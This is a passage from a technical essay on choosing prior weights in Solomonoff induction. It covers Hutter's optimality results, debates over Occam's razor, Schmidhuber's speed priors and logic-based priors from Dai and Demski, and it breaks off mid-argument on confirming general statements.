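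The restriction to short programs also matters. An engineer who knows a machine well may have good reason to give a weight of 1/2 to a hypothesis with a million-bit description. If the hypothesis is true, the error bound is 1 bit for the engineer's mixture and about a million bits for the universal weights. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because any program for the engineer's weights must contain almost the whole description of the favoured hypothesis, so K(v) is about a million too. Hutter's theorem therefore compares 2^-K only with weightings available to someone who has no detailed knowledge of the source, and it compares their error bounds, not their actual errors.

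### Trading one hypothesis against another

One might hope to select the weights by Pareto optimality instead. A predictor is Pareto-optimal if no other predictor does at least as well under every hypothesis on the list and strictly better under at least one. Hutter proves that the mixture is Pareto-optimal for squared error, relative entropy, the number of mistakes and any bounded loss, though not for every measure of distance.

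For expected loss, the proof is short. If a rival predictor did at least as well as the mixture's predictor under every hypothesis and better under one, its expected loss, averaged over the hypotheses using the mixture's prior weights, would be lower. But this average is the expected loss on sequences generated by the mixture, which the mixture's predictor minimises with every prediction, so no such rival exists.

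The proof holds for any positive weights in the mixture. Hutter accepts that every positive weighting is Pareto-optimal and leads to optimal predictions in the long run, so neither property can be used to choose between weightings. He regards Pareto-optimality as a minimum requirement for calling a predictor optimal.

The same averaging does, however, show what the weights mean. If a rival does worse than the mixture under just one hypothesis, by an amount Δ, its gain under any other hypothesis is at most Δ multiplied by the ratio of the first hypothesis's weight to the other's. With universal weights, one extra mistake under a hypothesis with a 20-bit description can save up to 1,024 mistakes under one with a 30-bit description, but only 1/1,024 of a mistake under one with a 10-bit description. Choosing weights therefore means deciding how to trade errors under one hypothesis against errors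 under another. Hutter thinks the universal weights make this trade well, because most possible sources produce pure noise, and a predictor that gives up a little under each of them can do very well under the few that have some structure.

### Mixtures that contain other mixtures

The weights of individual hypotheses can matter much less than their bounds suggest, because a list may contain hypotheses that are themselves mixtures.

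For example, we can add one hypothesis to scheme A that makes the same forecasts as the whole scheme B mixture. Suppose it gets a weight of 1/1024 and every other weight shrinks by 1/1024 of its value. Under scheme A alone, the log loss for a break after a million ones is 1,000,001 bits. In the enlarged mixture it is at most about 51 bits, 10 from the weight of the new hypothesis and 41 from scheme B's own loss. Whichever of the original hypotheses is true, the change adds at most 0.0014 bits of loss. Once 19 ones have appeared, the new hypothesis contributes more than half of the probability that a 0 comes next, so it hardly matters any more that scheme A's weights on late breaks are tiny.

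The full list of lower semicomputable semimeasures always contains a correction of this kind. The mixture with universal weights is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears on the list at some number j. Call it ξ*. For any positive weights w, even weights that no program can approximate, applying dominance twice gives

ξ(x) ≥ wⱼ ξ*(x) ≥ wⱼ × 2^-K(h) × ν(x),

where ν is the semimeasure of hypothesis h. The cost of h is therefore at most K(h) + log2(1/wⱼ) bits, however little weight w gives to h directly.

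Suppose the weights shrink rapidly, with wᵢ = 2^-(2^i), and j is 10. The weight of hypothesis 20 alone would allow an extra loss of up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 bits. But w₁₀ is 2^-1024, so the extra loss is at most K(h) + 1,024 bits. The 1,024 bits are the same for every hypothesis, and K(h) is small here because the number 20 has a short description.

Hutter notes that every positive weighting leads to the same universal distribution up to a constant factor, but warns that the constant may not be of "acceptable" size. The example used a generously small index, j = 10. If we number programs in order of length, a 500-bit program has a number of around 2^500. If ξ* needs a program that long, the weights 1/(i(i+1)) add about 1,000 bits to every hypothesis, which is a lot but not hopeless. The weights 2^-i add more than 2^500 bits, a number with 151 digits, and the weights 2^-(2^i) add even more.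 So how fast the weights fall still matters, because it affects the single weight wⱼ.

The correction also doesn't fix the previous section's mixture, which gives almost all its weight to a fair coin. Even if that mixture included ξ*, the weight of ξ* would shrink along with all the others, and the penalty for every hypothesis that relies on ξ* would rise by about 1,000 bits.

The optimal weights therefore aren't unique. As Hutter points out, we could give ξ* a substantial weight and every other hypothesis a weight of zero. The forecasts would be exactly those of the universal weights, even though no particular theory of the data would have any weight. This argument requires a class that contains its own mixture. The lower semicomputable semimeasures form such a class, but the computable measures, the finite-state sources and some of the logical variants don't.

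### Breaks at round numbers

A short program can turn a description of n into the hypothesis "n ones, then zeros", so this hypothesis has a description length of at most K(n) plus a constant. By dominance, a mixture with universal weights gives the string of n ones followed by a zero a probability of at least a constant times 2^-K(n).

The inequality behind Hutter's theorem supplies the other half. A sequence can break for the first time at only one place, so the probabilities of these strings, taken over all n, sum to at most 1. They are also lower semicomputable, by a short program. They therefore form a weighting of the numbers n, and no such weighting can exceed 2^-K(n) by more than a constant factor. Finally, the mixture's probability for n ones in a row never falls below the weight of "all ones". Dividing by it, we find that after n ones

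the probability that the next symbol is 0 = 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor.

Chernov and colleagues' lower bound on the loss at the break, mentioned earlier, is one direction of this result. The table compares the loss from a break, measured in bits. A "typical" number is one with no description much shorter than its binary digits, as is true of the great majority of numbers of a given size.

| Number of ones before the break | Scheme A | Scheme B | Universal weights, plus or minus a constant |
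|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 = 1,048,576 | 1,048,577 | 41 | K(20) |
| a typical number between 2^20 and 2^21 | over a million | 41 to 43 | 20 + K(20) |
| 2^1000 | 2^1000 + 1 | 2,001 | K(1000) |
| a typical number between 2^1000 and 2^1001 | over 2^1000 | 2,001 to 2,003 | 1,000 + K(1000) |

The probability of an immediate break falls steadily as the run continues under schemes A and B, but goes up and down under universal weights. With universal weights, a break after exactly 2^20 ones is about a million times as probable as one after a typical number of similar size, although the unknown constant makes this a rough guide at best. For a break after exactly 2^1000 ones, the ratio is about 2^1000, which makes any reasonable constant negligible.

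Whether the jumps are sensible depends on the source. If a person or a program set the length of the run, a round number is a good guess. If the run ends when a component wears out, there is no reason to expect it to end at a power of two.

In scheme B, the probability that a 0 will ever come is 1/(n+1) after n ones. Under universal weights, this probability also goes to zero if the ones continue, but more slowly than any computable function that decreases to zero. Let f be such a function. For each m, a program can find an n so large that f(n) is below 4^-m. The description of that n is only a constant longer than that of m, so a break after n ones has a probability of at least a constant times 1/m², which is far more than 4^-m when m is large. A mixture with universal weights therefore gives a high probability to the next symbol being 1 quite quickly, but the probability it gives to an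 eventual 0 falls very slowly.

### Whether the theorem justifies Occam's razor

Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is the advice to prefer simple explanations. Since 2^-K is high for exactly those hypotheses with short descriptions, Hutter suggests that his theorem may be read as a justification of the razor. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the universal weights accommodate both Occam and the Greek philosopher Epicurus. In their account, Epicurus taught that we should never disregard a theory consistent with the observations, and Occam taught that we should discard all but the simplest. The universal weights keep every consistent theory and rank them by simplicity.

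Hutter calls his own reasoning "more of a bootstrap argument", because he had already relied on Occam's razor when he restricted the hypotheses to lower semicomputable semimeasures, and because he compared 2^-K only with weightings that have short programs. He presents only the specific form 2^-K, which he did not assume, as a genuine result.

The inequality shows how much work these restrictions do. Rearranged, it becomes

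v(h) ≤ constant × 2^K(v) × 2^-K(h).

If a weighting has a 50-bit program, a hypothesis whose shortest description is 1,000 bits can't have a weight much above 2^-950. A short program can't give a complicated hypothesis a large weight, because the program would then provide a short description of that hypothesis. So anyone whose weights have a short program must give complicated hypotheses small weights, whether or not they intend to favor simple ones. This argument doesn't assume that simple hypotheses are more often true.

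In his 2016 article *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg also questions what simplicity adds to the convergence theorems, and his doubt supports the same conclusion. He does find that a mixture over computable measures assumes that a computable source generates the data. This is a substantive assumption about the world, and he considers it hard to evaluate. On this view, the apparent bias towards simplicity amounts to an assumption of computability.

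He supports this with a result about how the predictors can be written. In the program sum, each program contributes 2^-length because its bits come from fair coin flips. But we can replace the fair coin with any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and still get exactly the same class of universal predictors as the machine varies. One such measure is a coin that gives 1 with probability 3/4. A program of twenty 1s then contributes (3/4)^20, or about 0.003, and a program of five 0s contributes (1/4)^5, or about 0.001, so the program that is four times as long counts about three times as much. Since the same predictors can be written without always giving shorter programs more weight, it is hard to credit their success to a preference for short programs.

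Sterkenburg points out that every probability distribution corresponds to an assignment of code lengths in which more probable outcomes get shorter codes. Any predictor therefore favours what is simple according to some code. The advice to weight hypotheses by simplicity has no content until someone specifies a code, and an argument for one code looks much like an argument for particular assumptions about the data.

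Sterkenburg applies the point to a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues of neural networks with randomly drawn parameters. Such networks compute some Boolean functions much more often than others, and the probability of a function roughly halves with each extra bit of a complexity measure based on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. Mingard and colleagues see a similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting as the discovery of one particular bias. He thinks the next step is to ask what kinds of data suit that bias, and that the connection with a universal theory of simplicity doesn't help answer this question.

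These objections refute the claim that Hutter's theorem shows simple hypotheses to be more probable, but they don't refute his argument that the universal weights, 2^-K, are a safe choice. Someone who must choose weights that a program can approximate, and who knows nothing specific about the source, loses at most a constant in the bounds by choosing 2^-K, whichever hypothesis is true. This is a reason to use the universal weights even in a world that is not especially simple. The reason is weak when the constant, which depends on the reference machine, is larger than the number of observations.

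### Drawing a program at random

Another defence of simplicity weights avoids K. Lang (2025), in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, assumes that a computer program generates our observations and that we have no idea which one. He therefore feeds random bits to a universal monotone machine. Uniformly random observations would be unpredictable, but a uniformly random program tends to produce observations with patterns, because a short program is much more likely to come up by chance than a long one.

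The prior weight of a hypothesis is then the probability that the random bits begin with the code of some machine that produces that hypothesis. These are the weights from the program sum earlier, and Lang calls them the a priori prior. If we use 2^-K as the weights instead, the mixture and the program sum generally agree only up to a constant factor, unless we choose the machines specially.

A hypothesis with a short code always has a high weight under this prior, but a hypothesis with a high weight may not have a short code. Suppose that 2^900 different codes, each 1,000 bits long, produce the same hypothesis. Together they contribute 2^900 × 2^-1000 = 2^-100, as much as a single 100-bit code. Lang suggests that something like this might happen with physical laws that can be written in a huge number of equivalent coordinate systems. The prior therefore favours hypotheses that a random code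 is likely to produce, which may not be those with the shortest descriptions.

The difference disappears for individual strings. If many long programs print the same string, the codeword construction above produces a short program for it, because we can approximate their total contribution from below. To do the same for hypotheses, we would have to recognise when two programs define the same semimeasure. No general procedure can do that, because each semimeasure gives probabilities to infinitely many strings. Lang concludes that the a priori prior is probably not lower semicomputable and probably can't match 2^-K up to a constant.

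The a priori prior has two drawbacks. First, Hutter's theorem has no obvious counterpart for it, though the theorem covers only lower semicomputable weights and so doesn't show that 2^-K is better. Second, the a priori prior is more sensitive to the choice of machine. If we modify a universal machine to require every bit of a codeword to be repeated, the machine is still universal, but a codeword's contribution of 2^-100 becomes 2^-200, and no constant factor can offset such changes across all hypotheses. Lang credits Cole Wyeth with an argument of this kind. Wyeth also suggested that the two approaches might coincide if some program could list every lower semicomputable semimeasure exactly once, but nobody in the discussion knew whether such a list exists.

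The a priori prior needs only one machine, whereas Lang's version of 2^-K uses a second machine to define K. Lang regards 2^-K as "ultimately arbitrary", because the proof that its mixture agrees with the sum over programs to within a constant would also work for any other lower semicomputable positive weights. He still expects 2^-K to be the better basis for further theory.

The disagreement is about the weights, since both mixtures give sequences the same probabilities up to a constant. Different weights can even give identical forecasts, as an example from the discussion of Lang's article shows. Let hypothesis C be the equal mixture of hypotheses A and B. Weights of 1/3 on each of A, B and C produce the same forecasts as weights of 1/2 on A and 1/2 on B, so no observations could favour one of these priors over the other.

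Lang presents his derivation as a justification of Occam's razor from minimal assumptions. Sterkenburg's biased coin is a problem for it, because treating all bits of the program as equally likely is itself a choice. Lang considers the random program a useful model rather than a literal account of the universe, and he finds the dependence on a universal machine unnatural. He also guesses that with only a short history of observations, our evolved expectations may be a better guide than simplicity weights.

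### Description length and the number of parameters

Many scientific hypotheses come in families with adjustable parameters, such as a coin of unknown bias. For these, the description length of the family is only part of the total number of bits needed. Hutter gives a rough calculation of the rest. After n independent observations, we can typically estimate a parameter to an accuracy of about 1/√n. Specifying it that accurately takes about (1/2) log2(n) bits, so the total grows with the number of observations.

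*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* extends this to the program sum M and to a wider range of models. For each computable family with a prior over its parameters, the paper constructs a single monotone machine that draws the parameters at random, a little more precisely as time goes on, and generates data from them. The machine's probabilities stay within a factor of about 5.2 of the average over the family, however long the data. By dominance, the log loss of M on n independent observations then exceeds that of the best-fitting parameters by at most

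λ ln(n) − (m − 1) ln(ln(n)) + constant,

in natural-logarithm units, apart from random fluctuations that stay bounded in probability. The constant includes the length of the machine's code. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, measures the effective number of parameters, and m is a whole number that depends on the geometry of the family. In well-behaved families λ is half the number of parameters.

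Suppose that two such families fit the data equally well. The first takes 500 bits to describe and has 2 parameters, and the second takes 100 bits and has 42 parameters. Ignoring the smaller terms, their bounds are 500 + log2(n) and 100 + 21 log2(n) bits. The family with the shorter description has the lower bound for up to about a million observations, and after that the family with fewer parameters does. The paper assumes weights based on program length without arguing for them. Other weights would change the 500 and the 100, but not the terms that grow with n.

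## The view that weights should also fall with running time

Universal weights do not depend on how long a program runs. A program that needs a billion years to print its first symbol gets the same weight as an equally long one that needs a microsecond. To compute the universal predictor's forecasts, we would have to wait for all such programs, with no way of knowing when to stop. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. He published it as a separate paper in 2002.

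### Sharing out computing time in phases

The definition starts from an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits from the beginning for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 3-bit program therefore gets 1 step in phase 3, 2 steps in phase 4 and 128 steps in phase 10. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. If a program of ℓ bits needs t steps to print x, it finishes printing x in every phase i ≥ ℓ + log2(t).

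Schmidhuber postulates that all the data that take more than t steps to compute should have a total prior probability inversely proportional to t. Since the phases double in length, he halves the probability from each phase to the next:

S_Fast(x) = the sum over i = 1, 2, 3, … of 2^-i × (the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p that print x in phase i).

He also gives a procedure for drawing a sequence from this prior. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes i tosses, allows 2^i steps of computing. It then starts the universal machine. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, the procedure tosses the coin to supply the bit and halves the remaining time. Length therefore counts against a program twice, since a long program is unlikely to come up by chance and has less time to run if it does.

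Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, make this explicit. They show that, up to a constant factor,

S_Fast(x) = the sum of 2^(-2 × length(p)) / t(p, x) over all programs p for x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. They then propose a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) / t(p, x) over all programs p for x.

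The name comes from Levin's complexity measure Kt, the smallest value of length plus log2 of running time among the programs for x.

Take a 20-bit program that needs 2^30 steps, about a billion, and a 40-bit program that needs only 2^5 = 32.

| Prior | 20 bits, 2^30 steps | 40 bits, 2^5 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2^-20 | 2^-40 | about a million to 1 for the short program |
| S_Fast | 2^-70 | 2^-85 | 32,768 to 1 for the short program |
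| S_Kt | 2^-50 | 2^-45 | 32 to 1 for the fast program |

The two speed priors rank the programs in opposite orders. In S_Kt, one extra bit of length costs as much as doubling the running time, so a 20-bit advantage makes up for running 2^20 times as long. In S_Fast it makes up for running 2^40 times as long. The short program here takes 2^25 times as long as the other, which falls between the two. (The example is slightly idealised, because a machine needs at least 40 steps to read 40 bits. With 64 steps the ratio in the last row would be 16 to 1.)

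### Weights that change without evidence

The running time t(p, x) covers all the data so far, so it grows as the sequence does. A speed prior therefore doesn't give each program a fixed prior weight. Suppose two programs have both printed the first n symbols correctly, one in n steps and the other in n². Under universal weights, the ratio of their weights stays the same until one makes an error. Under either speed prior, the slower program's weight falls by a factor of n relative to the faster one's, even though it has made no errors.

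Schmidhuber proves a general version of this for S_Fast, and Filan and colleagues prove it for S_Kt. If some program prints the sequence within f(n) steps, the programs that take much longer than f(n) eventually contribute a negligible share of the prior. A slow program can regain a larger share if the faster programs make errors and are eliminated. The time penalty barely changes the relative weights of programs with similar speeds, such as those for "all ones" and "2^20 ones, then zeros", which both run quickly.

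### Bounds on the errors

Suppose an ℓ-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in at most n^c steps, for some fixed c. Its contribution to S_Kt is at least 2^-ℓ/n^c, so the log loss is at most

ℓ + c log2(n) bits.

For S_Fast the bound is 2ℓ + c log2(n) bits plus a constant. The halving argument from earlier applies to both priors, so the same bounds apply to the number of mistakes made by a predictor that always names the more probable symbol. If a 100-bit program produces the first n symbols in n² steps, a predictor using S_Kt makes at most 140 mistakes in the first million symbols, while one using the program sum M makes at most 100 on a sequence of any length.

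Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so S_Kt(x) is at most M(x)/n, and the log loss on any sequence of n symbols is at least log2(n) bits. By the same reasoning, all strings of length n together have probability at most 1/n, so S_Kt assigns zero probability to the sequence continuing forever. Some of the loss may therefore come from the probability assigned to the sequence stopping, rather than to wrong symbols.

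For random sources, Filan and colleagues assume that a program can calculate the probabilities of the true measure μ, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time, which means within some fixed power of n steps. They then build a machine that reads its input as a binary fraction and divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible outputs, with each string x getting a piece of width μ(x). The machine prints x once its input falls within that piece. Some input of at most log2(1/μ(x)) + 2 bits does this, and the machine runs in polynomial time, so

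S_Kt(x) ≥ μ(x) / (a polynomial in n).

With a universal mixture, the denominator would be a constant. The relative entropy Dₙ between μ and S_Kt can therefore grow, but no faster than a multiple of log n. Let L be the expected loss of a predictor that knows μ, with the loss at each step between 0 and 1. The S_Kt predictor's expected excess over L is at most

2Dₙ + 2√(L × Dₙ).

Since L is at most n, the excess is at most of order √(n log n), compared with √n for a universal mixture. The excess per symbol still goes to zero.

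This proof fails for S_Fast, which counts the input bits twice, so S_Fast(x) is only guaranteed to be at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. S_Fast does in fact predict fair coin tosses worse than the coin hypothesis does. A typical record of n tosses has no program much shorter than n bits, so S_Fast(x) can't be much more than 2^-n × 2^-n. Its log loss is therefore about 2 bits per toss, while the coin hypothesis loses only 1.

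The guesses could still be good if the forecasts for 0 and 1 stayed in the right ratio. But for a coin that gives 1 with probability 3/4, squaring the probabilities suggests forecasts in the ratio 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Such a predictor would correctly favor 1 but be overconfident. Filan and colleagues suspect that their theorem doesn't hold for S_Fast with random sequences, but they leave the question open.

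### The cost of computing a speed prior

Both priors are computable, meaning that a program can calculate them to within any chosen percentage. Filan and colleagues do this by running the phases of FAST until the remaining programs can add little to the total. After k phases, the missing part of S_Fast is at most 2^-k, but that of S_Kt may be as large as about 2/k, because so many long programs might print x as soon as the machine has read them.

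This difference greatly affects the amount of computation required. To calculate a value of around 2^-20 to within 1 per cent, the method needs 27 phases for S_Fast, or about 7 billion steps. For S_Kt it needs about 210 million phases, each twice as long as the last, and the total number of steps has about 63 million digits.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n symbols | at most exponential time | at most doubly exponential time |
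| Strings from a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial time | at most exponential time |
| Polynomial time for all strings | impossible | impossible |

The last row follows from a version of Putnam's argument. If a program could calculate S_Kt in polynomial time, another could print Putnam's sequence against S_Kt in polynomial time. S_Kt would be wrong at every step of that sequence, but its bound allows only a logarithmic number of mistakes. The same argument works for S_Fast. Filan and colleagues point out the parallel with Solomonoff's predictor, which is uncomputable for a similar reason.

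They also mention a predictor that Vladimir Vovk proposed in 1989, which does run in polynomial time. Unlike S_Kt, it requires the user to choose a limit on running time in advance, and it may fail on sources that exceed that limit. The gaps between the upper and lower bounds on computing time remain open, as does the question of whether better loss bounds are possible.

Recent work suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to these two priors. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives random programs a fixed amount of time to run instead of a gradual penalty. Its efficient prediction algorithm relies on the assumption that a certain kind of one-way function doesn't exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

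An older result by Russell Impagliazzo and Levin helps explain the assumption. As *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) describes it, they studied how to draw a random continuation of a string that some efficient random process has begun. They showed that we can do this efficiently for all such processes exactly when one-way functions don't exist. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) reports that roughly the same condition determines whether we can efficiently calculate the probabilities of a time-bounded universal distribution. Its own method avoids this calculation because it needs only approximate samples from the distribution.

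The practical case for speed priors is correct that a usable predictor must be computable, but computability alone doesn't make a predictor usable. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) adopts the speed prior as a more practical alternative to Solomonoff's, but then has to replace that prior with a finite, fixed-length version because running every program for every length of time is also impractical.

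### Whether the world is cheap to compute

Schmidhuber also defends the speed prior as a claim about the world. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) adopts Konrad Zuse's thesis that a deterministic computation produces the universe. This is a stronger assumption than Solomonoff's, which requires only that the probabilities be computable. A machine that produces our data would presumably have limited resources, so data that take a lot of computation should be rare. In *Speed Prior*, a lecture for Serious Science, Schmidhuber points out that most of the data generated on an ordinary computer take microseconds to compute, and very few files take days.

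*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes. FAST would be the sensible way to run them, since it computes each universe as quickly as its fastest program does, up to a constant factor. Observers who believed this but didn't know which phase they were in would have reason to think later phases less probable. The argument depends on whether such a programmer exists and wants to save time, and we have no evidence about either.

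This view leads Schmidhuber to some unusual predictions. He expects apparently random events, such as the decay of neutrons, to come from a short and fast pseudorandom generator. He concedes that this may be impossible to refute within any fixed time, since failing to find a generator doesn't show that there isn't one. He also gives the universe a probability of at most about 2^-n of lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far, and he expects large-scale quantum computing to work badly because it would need too many resources.

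The main objection to the view is that a true physical law may be short but slow to simulate. Suppose a 500-bit law predicts 1,000 binary observations perfectly. If simulating n observations takes n³ steps, the law's penalty under S_Kt is about 530 bits. If it takes 2^n steps, the penalty is 1,500 bits, more than the roughly 1,010 bits for a program that contains the data. More observations don't help, because each one adds a bit to the law's penalty and only about a bit to that of the program containing the data. A predictor based on S_Kt may therefore never learn such a law, however simple it is.

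Anyone who used the speed prior to guide research would also find it hard to discover a slow law. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares several priors by how much further compression of the data they lead us to expect. The speed prior is the most "conservative". Under it, there is almost no chance of further progress, on the assumption that someone would already have found any faster way to compress the data.

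Schmidhuber partly replies to this by arguing that the speed prior still dominates the resulting distribution and predicts well if the program behind the data is somewhat inefficient, or runs on a different computer from the reference machine. But his argument covers only moderate inefficiency, not an exponential slowdown. Another reply is that a predictor with limited time couldn't run the slow law anyway, and would do better with a fast approximation to it. That is a good reason to leave the law out of the calculation, but not to think it improbable.

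Even if the world is easy to compute, using universal weights instead of weights that fall with running time adds little to the log loss. S_Kt is computable, so it is still computable after its forecasts are rescaled to sum to 1. The rescaled version is therefore one of the hypotheses in the universal mixture, and the mixture's log loss exceeds that version's by at most a fixed constant on any sequence. The same is true of S_Fast. If we could compute the universal mixture, Schmidhuber's conjecture would reduce our loss by at most that constant, so the stronger reason to penalise running time is that we can't compute the mixture.

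## Weights over sentences, theories and definitions

Speed priors give less weight to hypotheses that take a long time to compute. Other proposals give positive weight even to hypotheses that no program can compute, by replacing programs with expressions in a formal logic. A formula can define a sequence without providing a way to compute it, as in "the i-th symbol is 1 if the i-th program halts, and 0 if it runs forever". A formula can also state a general claim, such as "all ravens are black", whereas a program that predicts black ravens represents that claim only implicitly.

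### Weighting definitions by length

Wei Dai, in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, sketches a prior based on second-order logic, which can make statements about all sets of objects as well as about all objects. Choose a theory in this logic whose language has an alphabet of n symbols. Every string of l symbols that defines an object X adds n^-l to the probability of X:

P(X) = the sum of n^-length(d) over all definitions d of X.

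X can be an infinite sequence of observations. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, each symbol takes 5 bits, so a definition of 40 symbols adds 2^-200. By Kraft's inequality, the total is at most 1 if no definition is the beginning of another. One way to ensure this, mentioned in the discussion of Dai's post, is to start every expression with a bracket and end it where that bracket closes.

The formula looks like the program sum M, but it also gives weight to definitions whose values we may not be able to determine. In Dai's example, the string "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1" defines a number. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. In the standard interpretation of second-order set theory it is either true or false, but no proposed deductive system can settle it. Dai would add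 the string's weight to the probability of 0 if the hypothesis is true and to the probability of 1 if it is false. The prior is then well defined, although we don't know what values it takes. He hopes a general method for handling uncertainty about mathematics would cover such cases. We already have to make decisions that depend on unproved statements, for example when we decide whether to look for a fast algorithm that may not exist.

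### What uncomputable hypotheses add

Suppose aliens show us a device and claim that it can tell whether any program halts. Plain Solomonoff induction has no hypothesis that computes the device's answers. A commenter on Dai's post points out that it can still use them, because "when the device says that a program will never halt, expect it to keep running" is a computable rule.

In fact the universal mixture can also predict the answers themselves quite well. Suppose the device reports on the first N programs in some fixed list. Anyone who knows how many of them halt can run all N until that many have halted, and conclude that the rest never will. The number takes about log2(N) bits to write down. By dominance, the mixture's log loss on all N answers is therefore at most

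log2(N) + K(N) bits, plus a constant.

For a million programs, the first term is about 20 bits. The loss grows without bound, but so slowly that leaving out the true hypothesis does little harm.

Other uncomputable sequences are much harder to predict. Ω, a number defined by Gregory Chaitin, is the probability that a self-delimiting machine halts when coin flips supply its program. It has a short definition, but its binary digits are so irregular that the universal mixture's log loss on the first N of them is at least N bits minus a constant, which is essentially no better than guessing. Dai's prior includes "the digits of Ω" as a hypothesis, so it loses at most a constant on the whole sequence. The predictive case for definitions therefore depends on whether anything in the world behaves like the digits of Ω, and we have no evidence that anything does.

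### The arguments from Tarski and Berry

Dai argues that even this prior isn't fully general. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines which sentences of arithmetic are true, and the same holds for any sufficiently strong formal language. Suppose the aliens now claim that their device decides the truth of every sentence in the second-order language. No string in that language defines what such a device does, so the prior gives the claim zero probability. Dai thinks we would give it a small positive probability.

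His other argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twenty words". Let P be any probability distribution over the whole numbers, and let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/(3↑↑↑3). The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. Since we can describe x in a line, Dai thinks a fully general prior should give it a far higher probability than P does, whichever P we chose.

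Several commenters reject the premise. They argue that the line about x includes P, which may take a long time to describe, and that if P is uncomputable, the line gives no way to compute x. They also argue that the line isn't a description for Solomonoff's predictor. Dai replies that we can't be sure physics rules out a device that finds x.

I think the two arguments make the same point. Dai's prior gives at least n^-l to anything that its language defines in l symbols. If the language could define the prior itself, it could also define x briefly, and x would have to be both probable and improbable. So the language can't define the prior, as we would expect from Tarski's theorem, because computing the sum requires knowing which strings are true definitions. A richer language can define the prior, but then x has a short definition only in that richer language. One commenter makes the corresponding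 point about truth, that no language in a given set can define the truth predicate for the whole set. Dai accepts that the problem affects more than logical versions of Solomonoff induction. He would still like either a prior that avoids it or a principled reason for giving some of these devices zero probability.

### Demski's random theories

In the discussion thread *prior over assertions*, Abram Demski (2009) asks what Solomonoff's prior would look like if its hypotheses were sets of axioms. Like programs, axioms may never yield an answer to a given question. Unlike programs, they may also yield a contradiction after producing predictions for a long time, and their weight must then be removed. Demski compares this with a machine that has a "self-destruct" command, which withdraws everything the machine has printed. Each set of axioms gains its weight at most once and loses it at most once,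 so the approximations still converge, but at any stage the true value may be higher or lower than the current approximation.

Demski published the finished proposal three years later in *Logical Prior Probability*. Demski first considers numbering all sentences and using M to predict their truth values as a sequence of bits. This fails because nothing in M's definition reflects that the bits stand for sentences, so M still gives some probability to the negation of A after we accept A. M also has to receive the bits in order, but no procedure can find the consequences of our axioms in the order of their numbers.

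He therefore builds the logic into the sampling. A simple grammar generates first-order sentences at random, choosing each quantifier, connective or symbol with a fixed probability. It generates a symbol's number digit by digit, with probability 1/11 for each of the ten digits and 1/11 for stopping, so the number in p7 has probability 1/121 and the number in p1234567 about one in 214 million. Long sentences are unlikely for the same reason.

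We build a random theory by repeatedly drawing a random sentence and keeping it if it is consistent with the sentences already kept. This process continues forever, and the prior probability of a sentence is the probability that the theory eventually contains it. Demski proves that these probabilities are consistent with the logic. The theory never contains a refutable sentence. Once it contains A, we can't add anything that contradicts a consequence of A, so the theory eventually contains every consequence of A. Provable sentences therefore have probability 1, and equivalent sentences have equal probabilities.

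No program can carry out the process, since none can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski gives an approximation that runs in rounds:

1. In round t, draw sentences until either A or its negation turns up.
2. After each draw, search for a contradiction for t steps, and remove the new sentence if the search finds one.
3. Record whether A or its negation turned up, and begin round t + 1 with an empty theory.

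The share of rounds that end with A converges to the prior probability of A, because undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows. Unlike the prior, which gives every provable sentence probability 1, the approximation can represent a mathematician who hasn't found a proof yet. Demski repeats Haim Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime. This was false, as someone showed in 1903, so together with his other beliefs about multiplication it implied that 0 = 1. The approximation treats a theorem whose proof is too long to find as an open question, and instances in its favour tend to raise its probability. Demski adds that he can't make this precise without further assumptions.

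To compare his prior with Solomonoff's, Demski encodes bit sequences as sentences and considers programs that can print the bits of a sequence in any order, excluding those that print two different values for the same bit. He conjectures that his prior and the resulting mixture each "exponentially" dominate the other. P exponentially dominates Q if, for some positive constants α and β, P(x) is greater than αQ(x)^β for every x. P's log loss can then be up to β times Q's plus a constant, whereas ordinary dominance allows only the added constant. If β is 3, a loss of 100 bits can become 300 plus a constant. That would still allow only finitely many mistakes on a deterministic sequence, but on coin tosses it could triple a loss that grows with every toss, a problem we met with S_Fast.

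The sketch behind the conjecture also has a gap. Its program reads random sentences for ever and prints what follows from them. But an endless stream of independent random sentences almost certainly contains some sentence and its negation, so Demski's rule would exclude the program. To avoid this, the program would have to skip inconsistent sentences, as the random theory does, and it can't reliably recognise them.

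### Confirming general statements

Demski concedes that under his prior the probability of a generalisation doesn't go to 1 as we observe more and more instances. An example shows why. Suppose that the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only objects with names, and that we find φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … all true. The claim "φ holds of everything" has a rival:

"0 is N, the successor of any N is N, something is not N, and φ holds of exactly the things that are N."

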